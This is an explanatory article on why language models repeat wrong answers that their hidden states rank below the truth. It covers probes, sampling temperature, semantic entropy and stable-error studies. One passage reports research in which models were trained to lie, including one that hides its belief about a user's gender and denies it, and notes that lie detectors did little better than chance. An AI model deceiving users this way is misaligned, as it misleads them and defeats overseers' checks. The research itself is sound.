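# When a language model repeats a mistake its internal states disagree with

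## What does it mean for a model's internals to disagree with its answer?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It usually picks among its predictions with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Some wrong answers therefore appear only some of the time, but others appear almost every time. In some of those cases, measurements taken inside the model rank the true answer above the one it keeps giving.

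Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) report a clear case in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, thirty times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered Caerleon, another town in the region, 29 times and the correct answer, Blaenavon, once. The researchers then used a small classifier to score each answer from the numbers the model had computed while writing it, and the single Blaenavon answer scored highest. They chose this question to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

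### From probabilities to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with the text "So long and thanks for" and only four possible next tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

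Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer to the same question every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "all" would come up about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the sampling is. The program divides every score u by τ before applying softmax:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

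Setting τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which makes sampling nearly greedy. Setting τ = 10 brings the probabilities of all four tokens close to 0.25.

Orgad and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so their counts of 29 for Caerleon and 1 for Blaenavon estimate the model's unaltered probabilities. The estimate is rough, since one Blaenavon in thirty samples is plausibly consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Still, Caerleon's lead is large, and raising the temperature shrinks it but can't reverse it. If each town were a single token, a lead of 29 to 1 would become 841 to 1 at τ = 0.5 and about 5 to 1 at τ = 2.

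### Hidden states and probes

A language model computes its scores for the next token by passing the text through a stack of layers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the process for non-specialists. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then replaces every token's vector with a new one, computed from that vector and those of the tokens before it. Because information only flows forward, only the vector for the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into scores for the next token. The step from hidden states to an answer is called the readout.

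A model computes a hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers, for every token at every layer. Its internals can disagree with its answer because one of these vectors can contain information that has little effect on the next-word scores that the readout produces.

A probe is a tool for finding such information. It is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states alone, without seeing the text. To build theirs, Orgad and colleagues had the model answer thousands of questions greedily and labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. They recorded the model's activations at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Then they fitted a logistic regression:

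p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the vector from the model, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model does not change. The probe is linear, so it can only take a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out Welsh geography on its own. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training data, the model must already have done most of the computation needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. For the World Heritage question, the researchers scored all thirty answers and kept the one with the highest p.

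The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. Orgad and colleagues' probe reached 0.85 on trivia questions with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

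A high AUROC doesn't establish that a model's internals disagree with its answer. The right and wrong answers in those pairs mostly belong to different questions, so a probe can do well just by telling easy questions from hard ones. In the same experiment, a probe that read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, reached an AUROC of 0.76. The relevant comparison for Caerleon is between two answers to the same question.

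### Three conditions for a contradicted error

A contradicted error, then, has to meet three conditions:

- The answer is false.
- The model gives it again in most or all repeated attempts.
- Some internal measurement ranks the true answer above it.

An answer that meets the first two conditions is a stable error, whatever the model's internal states. The number of repetitions required is a matter of convention. Orgad and colleagues require the same wrong answer in at least half of thirty samples, a threshold that "Caerleon" easily meets.

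Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give the third condition an exact form. Take all the pairs that match a correct answer to a question with a plausible incorrect one, and take any method S of scoring answers. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is the fraction of pairs in which S puts the correct answer higher:

K(S) = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of pairs)

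S can be external, using only the probabilities of the output tokens, or internal, using hidden states. If S is a probe, its training data must not have included the fact in question. In the Welsh case, the samples contain one correct and one incorrect answer, so there is one pair, and K is 0 when S is how often each town came up but 1 when S is the probe. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method beats every external one by a clear margin, on average over a set of facts. Hidden knowledge therefore describes a model on a dataset, whereas a contradicted error is a single case.

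Saying that the model "knows" the answer is Blaenavon means only that a measurable ranking of answers puts the true one first, and implies nothing about awareness. Using the word more loosely causes confusion, because papers define knowledge and belief differently. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge in terms of a scoring method, but *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, measures belief by whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions. If Mistral-7B-Instruct kept answering Caerleon however the question was phrased, it would count as believing Caerleon by the MASK standard, even though the probe ranks Blaenavon first. Researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, prefer the term "internal probabilistic knowledge"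 and argue that existing methods for probing it rest on flawed assumptions.

### Scattered errors, shared errors and lies

Another question from the same study shows a scattered error. Asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the model gave more than twenty different names. The most frequent, Barry Lancet, came up four times. The right one, Frederick Forsyth, came up once, as did Blaenavon in the question about the Welsh town. The model was right equally rarely on both questions, but it had a settled wrong answer for the town and no settled answer for the novel.

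If the probe had also scored Caerleon above Blaenavon, the error would have been a stable one that the internals share, and using the probe to choose among the thirty answers would have returned Caerleon again. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If that is right, many stable errors may be of this kind. Classifying an error this way is always provisional, because a better probe, or the same probe at another layer, might detect a preference for the truth that the first one missed.

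Whether such a case counts as lying depends on the definition. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as any false statement that a model makes while believing it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Caerleon would be a lie under that definition if the probe's ranking counted as a belief, even though the falsehood serves no purpose. The working definition in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) captures this difference better because it is based on behaviour. It requires that the model was instructed to deceive and that it got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. Caerleon meets neither condition, since nobody told the model to deceive and a plain question produces the wrong answer. *Did you lie?* applies a similar check in its test of prompted lying, keeping only trivia questions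 that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which would almost certainly have excluded the Welsh question.

Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie, including one that assumes the user is a woman and hides the assumption. When a user asks about it directly, the model's written reasoning includes "I do know the user is female" and a reminder to deny it, and its answer then denies it. Even on models like this one, whose written reasoning reveals the belief, detectors that use activations or output probabilities had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The researchers conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

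### Early attempts to read truth from hidden states

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce human errors, and that one trained for approval may produce errors its human raters can't detect. So they looked for the correct answers in models' hidden states rather than their outputs, without labelling any statement true or false. For each yes-no question they wrote out both answers as statements and searched the hidden states for a direction that gave the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, choosing it to minimise (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises giving both statements a probability of 0.5. On average this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2%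 for the models' own calibrated outputs. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the method went from 82.1% to 83.8%. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 statements on six topics, labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth, with average accuracies of 71% for one model and 83% for another. On 245 sentences that the first model had written itself, the best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after they adjusted the cut-off between true and false. In later, harder tests, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed on sentences as simple as negations.

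Azaria and Mitchell also suggest three ways a model could write a sentence that its hidden states mark as false. First, the model writes one token at a time and can't take any back, so its earlier words can lead it into a false statement. After writing "Pluto is the smallest", the version of GPT-4 they tried in March 2023 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. Second, a true answer may have many phrasings that split its probability, so that a single false phrasing is more likely than any one of them. Third, random sampling may pick an unlikely token that makes the sentence false.

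None of these explanations fits Caerleon well. Bad luck would not produce the same mistake 29 times in 30. The thirty answers contained only two names, so the tally did not miss other phrasings of the right answer. Commitment explains a sentence that goes wrong halfway through, but here the mistake is the town's name itself, and the model could still have written the other one. Something must be consistently making Caerleon the more likely answer.

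## How is a repeated mistake told apart from scattered guessing?

To find out whether an error is stable, researchers ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. They choose how many times to ask, what temperature to use, and how much agreement to require. These choices affect which errors count as stable.

### Two rules for calling an error stable

Orgad and colleagues, who sample at temperature 1, settled on thirty answers per question because the share of questions with at least one correct answer levels off at about that number. They then sort the questions into types by their tallies:

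- Refuses to answer: the model declines in at least half of the samples.
- Consistently correct: the right answer makes up at least half.
- Consistently incorrect: one particular wrong answer makes up at least half.
- Two competing answers: a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by five or less.
- Many answers: more than ten different answers appear.

These types cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA, the set of trivia questions that includes the one about the Welsh town. The types overlap by design. Asked which letter appears in none of the names of the fifty US states, the model gave the correct answer, Q, 15 times and X 15 times. The researchers present this as a case of two competing answers, but it also meets the rules for consistently correct and consistently incorrect.

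Orgad and colleagues also divide the consistently incorrect questions by whether the right answer ever appears. It did for Caerleon and for several weaker cases. Asked which French Canadian became Prime Minister of Canada in 1968, the model answered Jean Chrétien 21 times and Pierre Trudeau, the correct answer, 4 times. The same pattern appeared in an arithmetic problem that asks how much more one girl pays for 50 pencils than another pays for 30, at $4 each. The model gave the right answer, $80, once and the wrong answer, $16, 29 times.

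Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use a much stricter rule. They take the model's greedy answer, check that it is wrong, and draw fifteen more answers at temperature 0.5. The error counts as "self-consistent" if all fifteen have the same meaning as the greedy answer, and "inconsistent" if even one differs. Some of the errors they label inconsistent would therefore be consistently incorrect under Orgad and colleagues' rule.

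Sampling at a lower temperature partly offsets the strictness of requiring all fifteen samples to agree. An answer with Caerleon's observed frequency of 29 in 30 would appear in all fifteen only about 60% of the time at temperature 1, but about 98% of the time at temperature 0.5 if each town were a single token. For Chrétien, the same calculation gives less than 1% at temperature 1 and somewhere between a quarter and a half at 0.5, depending on how the five remaining answers were divided. More generally, a wrong answer with one rival needs a probability of about 95% to have an even chance of appearing in all fifteen samples at temperature 1. With sampling at temperature 0.5, it needs a temperature-1 probability of only about 82%. Both are above Orgad and colleagues' threshold of 50%.

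The two rules suit different purposes. The strict rule picks out errors that even extensive ordinary resampling is unlikely to expose. But it also guarantees that the samples don't include the right answer, so anyone testing whether a probe ranks the right answer higher has to supply that answer from outside. The looser rule lets in some fairly unsettled cases, but many of them include a right answer that the model produced itself.

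### Entropy as a measure of spread

Both rules reduce a tally to a yes or a no. Entropy measures the spread of the answers on a continuous scale. If answer i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the samples, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n answers differ. For the Welsh town,

H = −(29/30) ln(29/30) − (1/30) ln(1/30) ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 ≈ 0.15 nats

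For the novel *The Kill List*, Orgad and colleagues list 29 answers: Barry Lancet four times, David Martiniello twice, no answer three times, and twenty other names once each. So

H = −(4/29) ln(4/29) − (3/29) ln(3/29) − (2/29) ln(2/29) − 20 × (1/29) ln(1/29) ≈ 3.01 nats

The largest possible entropy for 29 answers is 3.37. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. That number is about 1.2 for the town and about 20 for the novel.

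These calculations treat each name as one answer, however the model phrased the sentence around it. With free-form text that takes an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups:

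SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c|x) ln P(c|x)

P(c|x) is the probability that the answer to question x falls in group c. The main version calculates it from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses only the sampled answers and takes P(c|x) to be the share of them in group c, as in the two examples above.

Grouping answers by meaning can flag a correct answer, as it did when Llama-2-70B-Chat gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the method counted these as two meanings. But across thirty combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences and 0.687 for a simple classifier trained on hidden states.

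### Why semantic entropy was limited to arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a misconception, it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or its reasoning fails systematically. In their view, these errors look like confabulations but arise from different mechanisms, so they need separate treatment.

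The limit also follows from the mathematics, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is true. In another of Orgad and colleagues' examples, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked which part of a garment classifies workers as white or blue. It correctly answered "collar" all thirty times, which gives an entropy of 0. If the model had said Caerleon thirty times instead of 29, the entropy would have been 0 there too. A threshold low enough to flag Caerleon at 0.15 nats would also flag every correct answer given 29 times out of 30.

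Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because their method beat classifiers that can in principle detect other kinds as well. A sizeable minority of errors could still be stable. A pilot study in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that semantic entropy could detect such errors. This could only work where the model has some uncertainty.

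### Stable errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. A separate model graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found one mistake.

Scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, while stable errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Stable errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

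The count can stay level while the questions behind it change, because a larger model may correct some of a smaller model's stable errors but give the same wrong answer each time to questions where the smaller model's answers had varied. Part of the trend may come from the fixed temperature. If larger models put more probability on their most likely answers, right or wrong, more of their errors will pass a test that requires fifteen identical samples. This would explain the trend without undermining it, since a user who asks a larger model again is still more likely to get the same mistake.

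### How well detectors work on each kind

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model. In one, all the wrong answers were stable errors. In the other, all were scattered. Both contained the same number of wrong answers, matched with the same number of right ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, given as AUROC, are typical:

| Detector | Scattered errors | Stable errors |
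| --- | --- | --- |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy falls furthest, but the way the test set was built almost guarantees this. An error enters the stable set only if all its samples agree, so its semantic entropy is close to zero. Right answers can't have much lower entropy, and some have higher entropy, so the detector can do slightly worse than chance. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable errors.

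The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a stable error doesn't force them to fail. Token probability, the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, is almost no help in telling whether the two Qwen models' consistently repeated answers are right. Its AUROCs on stable errors are 0.46 to 0.55.

Probes do much better. Their AUROC of 0.79 on stable errors is clearly lower than the 0.92 on scattered ones, but far above chance. Across all the models and datasets, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on stable errors and between 0.86 and 0.96 on scattered ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that the answering model's hidden states may not contain enough information to detect stable errors. That is reasonable as a conclusion about practical error detection, but their results also show that the hidden states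 contain a good deal of information about these errors.

The 0.79 may be an underestimate, because Tan and colleagues' probe, a small neural network, reads the hidden state at the last token. On trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.85 at the tokens of the answer itself but only 0.71 at the last generated token. This difference would matter less if the answers in Tan and colleagues' experiment were very short, since the last token would then be part of the answer. Even when a probe detects a stable error, that doesn't yet show that the model's internal states contradict it, because these scores compare answers to different questions.

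Orgad and colleagues used the hidden states of the greedy answer to predict what type of error a question would produce. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.84 for questions with many answers but only 0.67 for consistently incorrect ones. That agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that stable errors are harder to spot. On arithmetic problems, however, the same model's AUROC was 0.79 for many answers and 0.85 for consistently incorrect, so the difficulty may have more to do with factual recall than with stability itself.

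### What a second model adds

The last two rows of the table come from a method that Tan and colleagues call a cross-model probe. They feed the question and the first model's answer into a second model, the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

Here s_M is the score from the answering model's hidden states, s_V is the score from the verifier's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on separate validation data. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B for most models. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC on stable errors in every case, by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same dataset and by 0.05 to 0.10 for probes trained on the other dataset.

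Different models seem to make different stable errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B makes a stable error, only 9.6% lead Llama-3.1-70B to make the same one. This is some evidence against the idea that all models pick up the same mistakes from similar training text, but it is weaker than it looks because the Llama model has five times as many parameters and presumably knows many of the answers.

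The same caution applies to the gains. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B. On SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.825 with that model's hidden states alone to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, but the best λ was 1, meaning the smaller model's hidden states added nothing. With verifiers of only 3 billion parameters, the combined score rose by 0.01 to 0.02, which is better evidence that two models' hidden states can complement each other.

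Each small verifier, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on its own on answers it had not written, nearly as good as the 0.825 from the model that wrote them. Much of what a probe finds may therefore be available to any language model that reads the question and the answer, and may not be specific to the computation that produced the mistake.

### Consistency when the wording changes

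Repeated sampling holds the prompt fixed and varies the random draw. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) instead vary the prompt by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions, reordering the worked examples or paraphrasing the question. They remove the randomness by always taking the model's preferred option. A question's self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer. They call an error prompt-agnostic if the question's self-consistency is at least 0.8. A model that switches between just two answers reaches this threshold if it gives one of them for at least about 89% of the prompts.

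They tested sixteen older models with up to 30 billion parameters. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, so they would have similar scores on a benchmark that reports only accuracy. But reordering the options changed Llama-2-13B-Chat's answer at least once on 61% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on only 31%. In one question, the correct treatment for a pregnant patient was amoxicillin, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. The version without instruction training made the same mistake on the standard prompt but changed its answer when the options were reordered.

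The mix of errors also depends on the questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, were prompt-agnostic, whereas errors on Med-HALT varied much more with the prompt.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested four common detection scores, three based on the model's probabilities and one on the similarity between hidden states. For each of the sixteen models, they averaged each score over right and wrong answers, and again over consistent (prompt-agnostic) and inconsistent (prompt-sensitive) ones, then tested whether the averages differed at the 5% significance level. Across three benchmarks, the scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, but right from wrong answers in only 6 of 12, and in none of the four tests on TruthfulQA. Setting the consistency threshold at 0.7 or 0.9 did not change the overall pattern.

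They conclude that detectors track consistency rather than correctness. That goes a little too far, since half of the tests for correctness succeeded, and comparing averages discards much of what a score can show about individual answers. The conclusion also doesn't extend to probes, because none of the four scores was trained on answers labelled right or wrong. But for untrained scores, the result fits Tan and colleagues' well, although the two studies define consistency differently. An answer can stay the same across thirty samples of one prompt and still change when someone rephrases the question.

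### Newer models and reasoning

Most of these measurements come from small or old models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed larger commercial ones, using fifty samples per question that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected at temperature 1. In 77% of the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples. Of those high-agreement answers, 48% were wrong. Ding's figures imply that about seven in ten of the model's wrong majority answers reached 80% agreement, compared with just under half for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, which was about as accurate on the same questions.

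With only four options, some answers will agree by chance, and when Ding shuffled the options, part of the agreement turned out to reflect an option's position rather than its content. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record model versions. But a smaller repeat with a fixed prompt and recorded versions again found gpt-4.1 repeating its answers more often without being more accurate. An exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. It also found that GPT and Claude models shared confident errors more often than expected by chance, so the low overlap that Tan and colleagues measured may not hold for other models and kinds of question.

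Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured a different kind of consistency. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This is only a correlation across ten models, and it doesn't directly measure consistency across repeated samples.

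Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and one might expect this to break up stable errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the model itself. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

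C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them give answer a. The measure leaves out right answers, so unlike entropy, it distinguishes a stable error from a stable success. It is 1 for the Welsh town and about 0.02 for the wrong names in the *Kill List* answers.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, covering two model sizes and five benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. C also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems both modes got wrong at least twice, so the effect isn't simply due to reasoning leaving only the hardest problems unsolved. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, reducing the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37% to 14%. Larger models showed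 the same pattern of fewer mistakes overall but a higher chance that the remaining ones were repeated.

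## What shows that the correct answer is encoded in the model?

To show that a model encodes the correct answer to a question it keeps getting wrong, researchers have to compare different answers to that question. Orgad and colleagues compared answers sampled from the model, and Gekhman and colleagues also included correct answers that the model never produced.

### Where the signal is strongest

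Orgad and colleagues first trained separate probes at different tokens and layers and compared their AUROCs to find out which of a reply's hidden states to read. They did this for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version.

The signal was strong right after the question, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the reply went on, peaked at the tokens that carry the answer, and rose again, though less, towards the end. The researchers define these "exact answer tokens" as the ones that, if changed, would change whether the reply is correct, and they used an instruction-tuned model to find them in each reply. Middle and later layers usually worked best.

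The choice of token also made a large difference outside trivia. On arithmetic word problems, Mistral-7B-Instruct's AUROC rose from 0.74 at the last token of the reply to 0.92 at the exact answer. On Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by their jobs, it rose from 0.82 to 0.92. A score based on the model's outputs at the same tokens reached only 0.71 on the word problems and 0.53 on Winobias.

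Whether a probe can compare answers also depends on which token it is applied to. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same whichever answer follows, so a probe applied there gives Caerleon and Blaenavon the same score.

### Choosing one answer out of thirty

After choosing the token, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to select among a model's own answers, as they had for the Welsh town. They sampled thirty replies to each question, scored each reply at the last token of its exact answer, and graded the one with the highest score.

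They compared choosing by probe with taking the greedy answer, a random pick from the thirty, or the most frequent answer. If a model's hidden states and outputs favoured the same answers, choosing by probe would change little.

Over all TriviaQA questions, choosing by probe helped Mistral-7B-Instruct moderately. It was right 71% of the time, against 63% for greedy answers and 67% for majority voting. The gain was far larger on the questions the researchers call "mostly incorrect", the consistently incorrect ones whose samples include the right answer at least once. Majority voting scores 0 on these by construction. The other methods scored as follows:

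| Model | Questions | Greedy | Random pick | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | TriviaQA | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
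| Mistral-7B (base) | Winobias | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | TriviaQA | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | Winobias | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

One of the probe's successes was on a question about the star of the 1940 musical *Down Argentina Way* who became famous for extravagant hats. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Betty Grable 27 times and Carmen Miranda, the right answer, once, and the probe picked Miranda. In most cases the right answer came up more often. The accuracy of a random pick equals the average share of right answers among the samples, so 0.15 means the right answer came up four or five times in thirty on average.

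How impressive the probe's results are depends on how well an uninformative probe would do. If a probe gave every reply a different random score, it would do as well as picking a reply at random. If it gave all 29 "Caerleon" replies one arbitrary score and "Blaenavon" another, it would choose Blaenavon half the time. Real probes fall between these two cases, because replies with the same answer differ in their wording and so in their hidden states.

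On Winobias there are normally only two possible answers, so Mistral-7B-Instruct's 0.54 is weak evidence that its hidden states favour the right one. The 0.65 to 0.70 of the other three models is better. The 0.82 on arithmetic is convincing by either standard. For trivia the fair comparison probably lies below one half, since the samples often contain several wrong names, and 0.53 is then a real effect. The base version of Mistral, at 0.27 against 0.20, shows only a slight one. (The base and instruction-tuned versions face different questions here, because each model's own errors decide which questions count as mostly incorrect.)

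Choosing answers by probe can also lower accuracy. On trivia questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct mostly gets right, majority voting scored 0.99 and the probe 0.89, so the probe sometimes replaced a common right answer with a rare wrong one. For the base version of the model, the probe's overall accuracy was 62%, against 65% for majority voting. Orgad and colleagues therefore offer the method as a diagnostic tool, not a way to reduce errors.

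### When the right answer never comes up

The test can only find a right answer if it is among the thirty samples. When all the samples are wrong, whether they repeat one answer or vary, every way of choosing among them scores 0, whatever the hidden states contain. Orgad and colleagues report scores of 0 for the consistently incorrect questions whose samples never included the right answer, but these scores don't show whether the model encodes it.

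Which questions end up in this group depends partly on chance. If Mistral-7B-Instruct has a one in thirty chance of answering Blaenavon each time, there is about a 36% chance that none of thirty samples will contain that answer. The question would then be left out of the evidence, even though the model and its hidden states would be the same. Questions with the most stable errors are the most likely to be left out.

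Gekhman and colleagues closed this gap by adding the right answer to the pool themselves. Researchers can get a hidden state for an answer the model didn't write by feeding it the question and the answer, formatted as if the model had just produced that answer. The same pass gives the probability that the model would have written it.

Besides K, the share of right-wrong pairs that a scoring method orders correctly, they use a stricter measure:

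K* = 1 if K = 1, and K* = 0 otherwise

K* therefore asks whether the method puts every right answer above every wrong one. A single misplaced pair brings it to 0.

### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate both measures with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gives BMW a probability of 0.761, so it would answer BMW in about three out of four samples. This is a stable error by Orgad and colleagues' standard.

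The pool contains two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones. "Volvo Buses" is the one the researchers had to add, because it never appeared in 1,000 samples. They scored each answer in four ways, three of which use only the model's output probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Probability per token | "Is this correct?" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
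| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The first column is the probability that the model writes the whole answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The second is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for their length. For the third, the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability the model assigns to "correct". Papers often call this score P(True).

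Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share in which the right answer scores higher. By output probability, "Volvo" scores above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none of them, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and has a tie with "BMW Group" that doesn't count toward K, and "Volvo" scores above two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K and K* are both 1.

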